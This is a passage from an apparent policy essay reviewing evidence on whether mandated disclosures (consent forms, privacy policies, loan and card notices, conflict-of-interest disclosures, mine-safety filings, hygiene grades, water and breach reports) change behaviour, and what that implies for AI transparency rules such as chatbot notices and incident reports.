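Committees have weaknesses too. *Clinical Trial Ethical Challenges in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* treats recurring problems with consent as a sign that ethical oversight has also failed. It recommends training committee members to appraise trial plans, handle conflicts of interest and monitor what researchers owe participants after the trial. Emanuel and colleagues point out that the form is the only part of the consent process that committees assess. Committees can't easily judge the conversation between staff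 and patient, which may matter more.

Many committees insist on adding standard wording of their own to the form. This wording averages 463 words and is too difficult for most adults to read. Emanuel and colleagues also blame drug companies and research sites for worrying too much about legal protection. Text that protects the institution if a patient sues can easily make it harder for patients to find the information that would help them decide.

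Inspectors check the consent records once a trial is running. According to Cohen and colleagues, faulty consent procedures are the third most common reason the FDA sends warning letters to clinical investigators. An audit of 37 research centres found missing signatures, incomplete forms, outdated or otherwise incorrect versions of the form, and staff who had obtained consent without authorisation.

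The main defence of notices that people ignore is that they can help regulators and journalists even if their intended readers learn nothing from them. This is partly true in medicine. An inspector who finds an unsigned consent form has detected a breach, has a rule to judge it by, and can act on it. A missing signature may also suggest that the researchers were careless in other ways.

But inspectors find only the problems that show up in the paperwork. A trial with every signature in place will pass this check even if half the participants think their doctor chose the treatment for them. Even with a perfect set of forms, an inspector can't tell whether the drug is harming people unless somebody looks at the patients.

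### Documents that hardly anyone opens

A privacy policy tells people how a company will use their data. The company writes it, usually with no ethics committee to review it or nurse to explain it, and customers can choose whether to read it.

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that an average American would need 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. It argued that this time amounts to a form of payment. The estimate assumed that each person visited 1,462 websites a year and read each site's policy once. The average policy, based on those of the 75 most popular websites, was about 2,500 words long and would take ten minutes to read, according to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies*.

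That total depends heavily on how many sites a person visits. Dark Reading's *Research paper seeks to quantify loss of time* gives a range from 16 hours a year for the lightest users to 444 for the heaviest. Skimming would not save much time, since the 93 people McDonald and Cranor timed took about six minutes to skim a policy. These figures are estimates of how long reading would take on the web of 2008, not observations of what people do. Cranor, who studies these documents for a living, told Carnegie Mellon University, "I do not spend 244 hours per year reading privacy policies," as quoted in Tkacik (2017), *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*.

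The best evidence here on what people actually do comes from a related kind of document, the software licence agreement. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Tracking has an advantage over a survey, in which people may overstate how much they read.

Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it. At that rate, a company with 10,000 shoppers a month would have 10 or 20 who opened its terms, and very few who finished them.

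Bakos and colleagues infer that the main obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the terms, since comparing products online is so easy. If they are right, a law requiring companies to make the link to their terms more prominent won't achieve much. Shorter and plainer terms might, but even if they made people ten times as likely to open the document, at least 98% of shoppers would still buy without opening it.

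The result casts doubt on the argument that a few careful buyers can protect everyone else, which economists call the informed-minority hypothesis. In an earlier version of their paper, Bakos and colleagues (2009) drew this conclusion about the software market, where judges and scholars had relied on the hypothesis.

Such a small minority can put little pressure on a company. The invented chatbot company from the previous section has a million subscribers paying $100 a year, and fixing its chatbot would cost $5 million. Suppose it disclosed the chatbot's rate of dangerous answers in its terms, and two subscribers in a thousand opened them. If all 2,000 understood the figure and left, the company would lose $200,000. It would still save $4.8 million by not fixing the chatbot.

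The software study measured what shoppers do by themselves, so it provides little evidence of how much an intermediary could achieve with the same document. A newspaper, for example, might put a rate of dangerous medical answers in a headline, and its readers would learn the rate without opening the document.

A privacy policy might be similarly useful to a regulator because it puts a promise in writing, but someone still has to check that the company keeps it. If a company says it never sells health data, officials need access to its records, a complaint from an employee, or a test that follows the data as it leaves a phone.

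Unread terms can also hurt the people who skipped them. Suppose a salesperson says that a subscription has no cancellation fee, but page 12 of the contract imposes one. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of how ordinary people respond to contracts that result from fraud. Terms that people had ignored when signing still had a significant and harmful psychological effect on them once they discovered the deception. A customer who finds the fee on page 12 might blame themselves for not reading it and never complain, in which case the accurate disclosure would have made it less risky for the salesperson to lie.

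## What have financial disclosures changed?

Financial disclosures are easier to judge than consent forms or privacy policies, because researchers can use financial records to measure their effects. If a lender has to explain what a loan costs, for example, researchers can check whether its customers then borrow less. Financial disclosures have helped investors the most and borrowers a little, but they have sometimes left people taking advice worse off.

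### Borrowers

A payday loan is a small cash advance due on the borrower's next payday. US lenders typically charged $15 to $17 per $100 in 2008. People who can't repay on time often renew the loan and pay the fee again, and the annual rate is usually well over 400%. Lenders already had to state that rate in the loan paperwork.

Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether a clearer explanation would change what borrowers did. At 77 stores of a large US payday chain, staff handed over the cash in envelopes, which had a message printed on them on randomly chosen days. One message showed how the fees add up, with $300 borrowed for three months costing $270 from a payday lender and $15 on a credit card. Another compared the payday rate of 443% a year with the rates on more familiar loans, and a third showed how often people renew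 a payday loan before paying it off.

Over roughly the next four months, borrowers who had seen the fees in dollars took out a loan in about 48% of pay periods, compared with 54% for those given an ordinary envelope, a relative reduction of 11%. The other two messages had weaker or less consistent effects, and a savings planner that some borrowers also received had no effect.

Borrowers could have worked out everything in the successful message with a calculator. But many didn't understand the annual rate, even though they had been told it, as the law required. When the researchers later phoned some of the borrowers, about half said they didn't know the rate, and many of the others put it at around 15%, apparently mistaking the fee for the rate.

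The study followed only one chain's loans, so some people may have borrowed elsewhere instead. But the effect was just as large at stores with no competitor nearby, although only 66 borrowers used those stores. A bigger limitation is that the lender's behaviour stayed the same throughout, as Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out. Economists wrote the text on the envelopes, and the lender handed them out. A lender that depended on renewals for its income and had to write its own message would have good reason to make it less effective.

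The CARD Act, a 2009 US credit card law, provides a much larger test. It required banks to print on each monthly statement how long the customer would take to clear the debt by making only minimum payments, and what monthly payment would clear it in three years. It also limited fees. Banks could no longer charge customers for going over their credit limit unless they had agreed to this in advance, and the usual late fee fell from about $40 to $25.

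*Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, uses data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. It estimates that the fee limits saved customers $11.9 billion a year. It also estimates that the notice raised the share of customers making roughly the three-year payment from 5.3% to 5.7% and saved them at most $57 million a year in interest, less than 1/200 of the savings from the fee limits.

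That comparison is somewhat unfair to the notice, because many people who banked online never opened the full statement. Banks might also have recovered some of the lost fees by charging more interest. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this, but their data can't rule out that banks recovered up to 61% of the money. Even at 61%, the fee limits would have saved customers about $4.6 billion a year, about 80 times the most the notice could have saved.

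The fee limits helped even customers who did nothing. People paid late about as often as before, but each late payment cost them less. The notice helped only if someone read it and then paid more every month. Some customers may have taken the three-year payment as a recommendation and paid less than they would have otherwise.

Better design can help people understand a loan, at least when someone asks them to study the form. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, tested 819 recent mortgage customers for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Half used the existing forms and scored 61% on average. The others used a redesigned form that left out confusing or less important details, and they averaged 80%. The table shows the share of people who got some of the main points wrong.

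| What the borrower had to identify | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with redesigned form |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| A penalty for refinancing within two years | 68% | 44% |
| The amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans was cheaper | 37% | 24% |
| A large final payment | 30% | 30% |

Lenders' duties to provide the existing mortgage forms dated from 1968 and 1974, as Lacko and Pappalardo (2008) note in *Improving Mortgage Disclosures*, and the FTC's cases against deceptive lenders had shown that the forms did not prevent deception. After lenders had complied for decades, most people in the test still could not find the total up-front charges on the forms. People with good credit did only slightly better than people with poor credit, so the problem was not confined to inexperienced or desperate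 borrowers.

Adding true information can also make a form worse. Mortgage brokers arrange loans from other companies, and a lender may pay the broker more for a loan with a higher interest rate. In 2002, the US housing department proposed requiring brokers to disclose this payment. Banks that lent directly to customers would not have had to disclose their similar profit.

In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), Lacko and Pappalardo showed about 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two loans. Without a disclosure of the broker's compensation, about 90% correctly identified the cheaper loan. With it, only 63% to 72% did, depending on the wording. When the two loans cost the same, many people who saw the disclosure thought the broker's loan was more expensive, perhaps because they mistook the compensation for an extra charge. The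 researchers had shortened the forms so that people would notice the disclosure. In a real sale, some borrowers would not have read it, so fewer would have been confused.

### People taking advice

A loan broker has a conflict of interest, because the loan that pays the broker most may not be best for the customer. Doctors, financial advisers and auditors can face similar conflicts. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy for dealing with conflicts of interest involves disclosing them. The idea is that people who know about a conflict will be more sceptical of the advice.

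In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this idea with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name describes the experiment in full. Some of the 147 students acted as advisers and could examine each jar closely. The others, here called clients, saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away, received an adviser's suggestion and estimated what the coins were worth. Clients earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers earned more when the client was accurate, but others earned more when the client guessed too high. Only some of the clients learned of this conflict.

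| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's average earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Clients became more sceptical, but the gap between the suggestion and their own estimate grew by only about $2.50. Their estimates were less accurate than those of clients who knew nothing about the conflict. They also earned less while their advisers earned more, though the differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

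Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is moral licensing, where having warned the client can make exaggeration feel fair to the adviser. The other is strategic. An adviser who expects the client to adjust the suggestion downwards may make it higher to compensate.

Clients make this mistake, which researchers call insufficient discounting, partly because people's guesses tend to stay close to a figure they already have in mind. In another experiment, students estimated the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggestion of either 422 million or 141 million. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, even when the students were warned that the source was trying to make them guess too high or too low.

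A flaw in the coin experiment was that students tended to undervalue the jars, so an adviser who exaggerated could accidentally push a client closer to the truth. Clients who knew about the conflict estimated $18.14 on average, almost exactly the true average of $18.16. They still did worse because their individual guesses were more scattered.

Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of local houses from much better information. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,394. This time clients discounted the advice significantly and in the right direction, but disclosure affected each side's earnings in much the same way as in the first experiment.

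Sunita Sah and colleagues later found in experiments that disclosure can also make people trust advice less and yet feel more pressure to follow it. A patient whose doctor mentions earning a fee for each person who joins a trial may worry that refusing would look like an accusation. People also rarely ask for a second opinion, partly because it takes time and money and partly because they don't want to insult their adviser.

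Other results favour disclosure. Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. This is much better for the client than a warning, because the adviser then has no reason to mislead them. Cain is less hopeful, arguing in a thesis that an adviser may instead rearrange the payment so that it no longer counts as a conflict under the rules.

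Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss experiments in which feedback, penalties or professional norms seemed to prevent the harm. They doubt these results apply widely, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In practice, a doctor with ties to a drug company, for example, may sincerely believe in the drug. This objection seems fair, although Cain helped run the original experiments and is not a neutral judge of findings that contradict them.

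The original experiments were also unrealistic because the advisers were anonymous and had no licence or career to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers did have reputations to protect. They conclude that even then, compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. These studies show that disclosing a conflict can backfire, but they don't establish how often it does among working professionals.

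### Investors

US laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to disclose their finances, and economists argued for decades about whether this had helped anyone. In 1964 George Stigler compared new share issues from before and after the creation of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these laws, and concluded that investors had gained little. In 1973 George Benston compared companies that already published their sales figures before the 1934 law with companies that the law forced to start, and found no measurable benefit.

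Neither study made a very good comparison. Stigler compared periods before and after the Great Depression and the Second World War, so many things besides disclosure had changed. In the other study, companies that chose to publish their sales may have differed from those that didn't in ways that affected their share prices.

A change in the law in 1964 provided a better test of disclosure rules. Until then, the rules had applied to companies on the stock exchanges but not to large companies whose shares people traded through dealers. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) studied what happened when Congress extended the rules to this second group. Shares in the companies that had to change the most to comply rose by about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun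 to do so. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that the benefits to shareholders substantially outweighed the cost of complying.

This is good evidence that investors valued the rules, but the exact reason is unclear. Perhaps managers who had to publish their accounts wasted less money. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of insiders, who could no longer profit as easily from knowing more than other shareholders. And a higher share price doesn't prove that the company treated its workers or customers better.

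The Dodd-Frank Act, a US law passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. According to ISHN's *Wall Street reforms will open mining companies' safety records* (2011), these records cover serious violations, proposed fines and "imminent danger" orders, which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards. The government's mine safety agency already published this information on its website.

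*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners don't. Woody puts the number of SEC-registered owners at 151 in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. After these owners were required to include mine-safety records in their financial reports, inspectors found about 11% fewer violations per hour at their mines than they otherwise would have, and injuries fell by 13%.

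Mine operators report their own injuries, so the drop in reported injuries could partly or wholly reflect underreporting. But inspectors record the violations, and those fell too. Productivity also dropped by 0.9%, as one would expect if mines were spending more time on safety. Still, publicly traded companies may differ from private ones, and something other than disclosure could have put more pressure on them in the same years.

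Investors' reactions suggest that the information had more effect when it appeared in SEC filings, which Christensen and colleagues call "the billboards of the financial community". According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an SEC filing as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. The typical share price also fell by an extra 1.4 percentage points when a violation appeared in both places, equivalent to $14 million for a company worth $1 billion.

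### What investors have that borrowers lack

Some of the advantage comes from the information itself. SEC filings follow a standard format, and the law firm Ogletree notes that mining companies must report on each mine separately, using the safety agency's identification numbers. An analyst can look up the same mine in the agency's records and check whether the company has left anything out. Outside auditors examine companies' annual accounts, and false statements can lead to enforcement and lawsuits.

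But credit card statements also have standard notices, and banks also answer to regulators. The CARD Act notice still did very little, even though it was accurate. The biggest difference between company reports and card statements is probably who reads them. Fund managers and analysts read company reports for a living and may control millions of dollars, while a cardholder has one debt and plenty of other post to read.

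When professional investors trade on what they read, the share price then passes the effect on to other shareholders. If a few large funds sell a company's shares because of a dangerous mine, the price falls for every shareholder, including those who have never heard of the mine. The company's managers see the fall the same day, and many of them own shares. By contrast, when a careful borrower refuses a payday loan, the lender loses one fee and everyone else pays the same price as before. Investors therefore come much closer than consumers to completing the action cycle.

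Even audited financial disclosures can fail badly. Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in 2001 after overstating its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars in its published accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct or expose the errors. By 2000, many accounting firms were earning more from consulting than from auditing, and they often did both for the same client, which gave them a reason not to upset the companies they audited.

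The professional readers did no better. Cain reports that 11 of the 16 analysts who followed Enron were still recommending its shares less than a month before the bankruptcy. Enron had paid investment banks $323 million in fees since 1986, and many analysts worked for banks that wanted this kind of business. Regulators responded with reforms that required auditors and analysts to disclose their conflicts of interest and also separated auditing from consulting. Given the coin-jar results, separating the two jobs looks safer than disclosure.

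### How much of the credit belongs to disclosure

The evidence from 1964 can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of SEC enforcement, because the companies became subject to both at the same time. The mining study separates them better, because inspectors were already visiting both groups of mines and both sets of records were public. The main change was that one group's records also went to investors. If the comparison between the groups is sound, disclosure to investors caused the 11% fall in violations and the 13% fall in injuries.

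The filings could reduce injuries only because inspectors were already finding dangers in the mines and judging them against safety rules, and the agency could already fine owners or order miners out of unsafe areas. Detection and judgement, two parts of the test for oversight, were therefore in place before Dodd-Frank, and the filings added to the consequences. The improvement was also modest. A mine that would otherwise have had 100 injuries still had about 87, and preventing those remained a job for safety rules, inspectors and the company.

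The payday loan experiment shows that a disclosure can have some effect with much less support. An honest, easily understood message can persuade some people to avoid an expensive product, even if nobody else reads it. But the message in that experiment came from independent economists and described a fee that anyone could look up. Investors could not respond to a dangerous AI model as they did to a dangerous mine unless an auditor or another outsider had examined the model first.

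## When has disclosure changed the conduct of the discloser?

Restaurant hygiene grades are the most famous apparent success of disclosure, but a later reanalysis largely overturned economists' finding that the grades in Los Angeles County had cut food poisoning. The county had inspected restaurants for years before its window grades took effect in January 1998. As with the mine-safety filings, government inspectors do the measuring, and the law brings their findings to more people. Nearly 30 places around the world, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted similar schemes. The best evidence of this kind now comes from drinking water.

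### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records, tax data on restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions. They found that the hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the grades, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A had about 5% more revenue than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illnesses fell by 20%.

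Inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could drive customers away, which would raise scores even if kitchens stayed just as dirty. Jin and Leslie therefore took the fall in hospital admissions as evidence that restaurants had become cleaner.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, took up the question while designing a grading experiment in Seattle. They had planned to judge it by hospital admissions, but these varied too much by chance for them to detect even a 20% fall. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they collected hospital records going back to 1983, whereas Jin and Leslie's had started in 1995. They added laboratory-confirmed cases of illness, which are much more common than hospital admissions.

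The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit Southern California, peaked around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from contaminated eggs at one large ranch. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak did not reach, so the drop in cases as the outbreak ended looked like an effect of the grades. The table compares salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

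| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed its grading policy, but the estimated effect was still about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

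Jin and Leslie's original statistical model also wrongly assumed that food poisoning outside Los Angeles followed the same trend as other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, which they used as an extra comparison. Food poisoning was falling there while the other illnesses were rising. Correcting this mistake made the apparent effect smaller, and the effect disappeared when Ho and colleagues also compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California.

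Jin and Leslie, in their 2019 reply, stand by their comparison with the whole state but accept that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles grades may have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, respond that the supposed effect appeared everywhere in the first three months of 1998. Inspectors visited each of Los Angeles's roughly 20,000 restaurants only once or twice a year, so many wouldn't have had a grade by then. The outbreak is a much more convincing explanation.

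Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings about scores and revenue, which may well be right. But without the hospital evidence, it is hard to tell whether the higher scores came from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Leniency is plausible, since the Transparency Policy Project (2015) describes research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

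*Digitizing Disclosure*, a newer study in San Francisco, gives more reason to think that restaurants respond to disclosure. It found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get another. However, this disclosure still relied on inspectors' scores.

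### Drinking-water reports

Since 1999, US water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants in the water and any violations of legal limits. The limits are older, and suppliers were already reporting violations to their states.

*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail an annual water quality report to every household, while smaller ones only had to make it available. The mailing requirement reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. These suppliers had previously broken the rules about once every two years, so the overall reduction would mean about one violation every three years.

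Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the research to 46,900 suppliers across the country. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only had to provide the report on request, while larger ones had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. The researchers matched these larger suppliers with similar smaller ones and compared how their violations changed. They estimate that disclosure reduced health-related violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least four years. For every 100 suppliers that had to publish, that is a drop from about 13 violations a year to 8 or 9. The evidence that mailing the report or posting it online reduced violations further was less reliable.

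It is not obvious why the reports worked. Households can't switch water suppliers, and drinking water is such a small part of what suppliers sell that their sales would hardly fall if everyone drank bottled water. In an earlier commentary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead suggested that suppliers probably feared a political backlash. But the national study found that suppliers responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income, education or politics, which makes political pressure a less likely explanation.

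Baker and colleagues now think it most likely that suppliers learned how to prevent violations and improved their processes. They concluded this mainly by ruling out the alternatives, as they had no data on what the suppliers did. Embarrassment would also fit the evidence, since a manager who has to put a violation in the newspaper might work harder to avoid the next one, even if no customer would have complained.

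The study counts recorded violations and doesn't measure water quality, which is the main reason for doubt. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that suppliers chose their samples strategically to avoid violations, and checking for this nationally would have required going through paper files on every supplier. States also correctly reported only about 76% of health-related violations to the federal government, so the official data have gaps. Random gaps would make an effect harder to detect, but if the new reports gave suppliers a reason to hide violations, the 33% figure is too high.

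Baker and colleagues checked for one kind of gaming. Suppliers can kill bacteria by adding more disinfectant, but this creates by-products that may cause cancer. Violations of the limits on these by-products did not rise as bacterial violations fell. Despite its weaknesses, the study is stronger evidence than the restaurant studies, because it covers tens of thousands of disclosers and the result held when the researchers extended their analysis from one state to the whole country.

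### Notices about stolen data

By the end of 2009, 45 US states required companies to tell people when a data breach had exposed their personal information. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated the laws' effect on identity theft using differences in when states passed them. They used complaints that victims had made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 rather than counts of breaches, because many breaches only become public once a law requires companies to report them.

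The study found that state data breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of identity thefts with a known source, so the laws would have prevented at most about 21 of every 1,000 such thefts. Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an early version of the study, which used less data (up to 2007), found a reduction of only 2%.

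Even if identity theft really fell, companies may not have changed their conduct. In a draft of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues explain that the laws could work in two ways. Companies might improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of notifying people, or recipients of the notices might protect themselves by closing accounts or freezing their credit. The 6.1% figure includes both effects. If it came entirely from customers protecting themselves, the notices would have been useful, but the companies' security would not have improved.

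Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers punish a company that has had a breach. In 2014, criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the largest US home-improvement chain. The researchers studied 20 weeks of debit-card sales at 302 of its stores. They reasoned that angry customers could easily leave the 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, within three miles. Sales at those stores did not fall significantly compared with sales at the other 114.

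Hydari and colleagues conclude that breach laws may be ineffective, but their results are too imprecise to show that. Sales could have fallen by more than 10% within the margin of error. The number of visits is a better guide, and it probably didn't fall by more than about 5%. But Home Depot's revenue was about $83 billion a year, so losing even 1% of its sales would have cost it about $830 million. The company might also have had other reasons to improve its security. It warned investors that the breach could lead to lawsuits and repair costs, but didn't mention losing customers.

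Brian Krebs, an independent journalist, reported the Home Depot breach before the company did. Criminals had been collecting card numbers for months by then, and Home Depot had apparently not noticed. A duty to report breaches could not have revealed this one until someone detected it.

### Factories that report their own pollution

Since the late 1980s, US factories that release more than a certain amount of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them in the Toxics Release Inventory. Romanosky and colleagues summarise two studies of how investors and companies reacted. In 1995, Hamilton found that companies' share prices fell by 0.3% on the day of the first disclosure, a loss of $4.1 million in stock value. In 1997, Konar and Cohen found that the companies with the largest unexpected falls in share price later reduced their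 emissions the most.

The action cycle seems to have worked here, with investors reacting to the figures and companies then responding to investors. But factories supply the emissions figures themselves and can often use estimates instead of measurements. A factory can report lower emissions by changing how it estimates them, without releasing any less. The companies that investors punished hardest had the most to gain from reporting lower numbers, so Konar and Cohen's result could partly reflect changes in reporting rather than in emissions. Measurements of the air and water nearby would provide an independent check, as inspectors' records did for the mines.

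### Making the figures look better

Disclosers can sometimes improve an accurate figure without improving what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a heart surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 2% chance of dying, and 10 very ill ones, who each have a 20% chance. On average, 3.8% of the surgeon's patients will die. If a public report card shows the death rate, the surgeon can cut it to 2% by turning away the 10 sickest patients. The reported rate falls by almost half, but the surgeon is no better at surgery, and the patients in most danger lose their operation.

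A report card can adjust for how ill the patients are, but a surgeon may notice a risk that isn't in the records and turn the patient away. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues, which concluded that report cards on heart surgery left society worse off because of this kind of selection.

Since January 2023, US packaged foods have had to list sesame as an allergen. Some companies responded by adding a little sesame flour to products that had not contained it and listing it on the label. Stray seeds are hard to keep out of bread in a bakery that also makes sesame buns, and the law made adding sesame cheaper than keeping it out. The labels were accurate, but people with a sesame allergy had fewer foods they could eat.

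Nutrition labels have influenced some shoppers. Romanosky and colleagues describe a study by Mathios in which the fattiest salad dressings lost the most market share in a New York grocery chain after labels became compulsory. But the labels are not always accurate. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that 48% of the products the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA later gave up random sampling, as did the agriculture department, which oversees meat labels. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

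Competitors can sue over deceptive labels, but consumers cannot do so under federal law. Consumers therefore have much less protection than the label's standard layout suggests, because anyone can read the vitamin content on a carton of juice but checking it takes a laboratory.

### What the successes have in common

The more successful schemes disclose a simple result that bears directly on what people care about. A water supplier can report whether it exceeded the limit for bacteria, and a diner can understand a hygiene grade without knowing how a kitchen works. Some important qualities are harder to reduce to a grade. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005), Leslie warned that a report card for health insurers might not work as well as restaurant grades, because some people want the cheapest care and others want the best. Insurers might also concentrate on whatever the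 report card measured, as the invented surgeon did.

The disclosure also needs a check that the discloser doesn't control. Restaurants can't write their own grades. Water suppliers take their own samples, but they must follow testing rules and answer to state regulators. A company that hides a data breach risks exposure by a journalist, a bank or customers who find strange charges on their cards. Checks on the toxics inventory and nutrition labels are weaker, and a false figure can go unnoticed for years.

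Finally, someone has to be able to act on the information. Diners can choose another restaurant, and people whose data have been stolen can freeze their credit. Customers could do very little in response to the water reports, yet violations still fell. But regulators could already enforce the limits, and the suppliers' own managers could change how they treated the water. As with the mine-safety filings, publicity reinforced existing standards and enforcement, so publicity alone may not produce the same results.

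Anyone can open a chatbot and check whether it displays an AI-use notice, but the notice includes no measurement of how the chatbot performs. "I am an AI" is like a sign saying that a building is a restaurant. To produce something closer to a hygiene grade, an outside tester would have to put the same medical questions to every chatbot and publish the results. The tester would have to keep changing the questions, because developers might train their chatbots to do well on them.

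A training-data summary doesn't measure an outcome, and outsiders have no reliable way to check it. It describes what went into a model, but a developer can compensate for flawed data during training, for example by giving more weight to groups that the data underrepresent. Shen and colleagues point out that an outsider usually can't verify the summary by questioning the model, because a model can learn from a book without ever reproducing its text. But an author who finds a pirated copy of their book listed may be able to sue. That could change how developers acquire books, though it would put little pressure on them to fix dangerous answers.

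Incident reports come closest to the successful schemes because they describe a harmful or dangerous event and go to an authority that may be able to respond. But the developer usually has to notice the incident first. Home Depot missed the theft of 56 million card numbers, and a chatbot's bad advice to one person would be much easier to miss.

The number of incident reports would also be a poor measure of safety. Suppose one developer searches its records carefully and reports 20 incidents, while another hardly looks and reports two. The first may well have the safer system, but a public ranking based on these counts would place it lower and give it a reason to stop looking. An authority would need an independent way to find incidents, such as user complaints or access to the developer's records, to tell a safe company from one that wasn't looking.

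## What changes when people are told they are dealing with an AI?

Telling customers at the start of a sales call that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7% in a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones.

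Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was as competent as before. The notice had a large effect, but it did not depend on how well the chatbot behaved. A chatbot that misled its customers would have had to make the same announcement, and would presumably have lost just as many sales.

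The loss would probably be smaller today. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly, and about half of American adults now use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS. The people in the experiment also hadn't asked for the call. Someone who opens a chatbot to ask about their epilepsy tablets already knows it is an AI, so a notice changes much less.

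### The cost of admitting it

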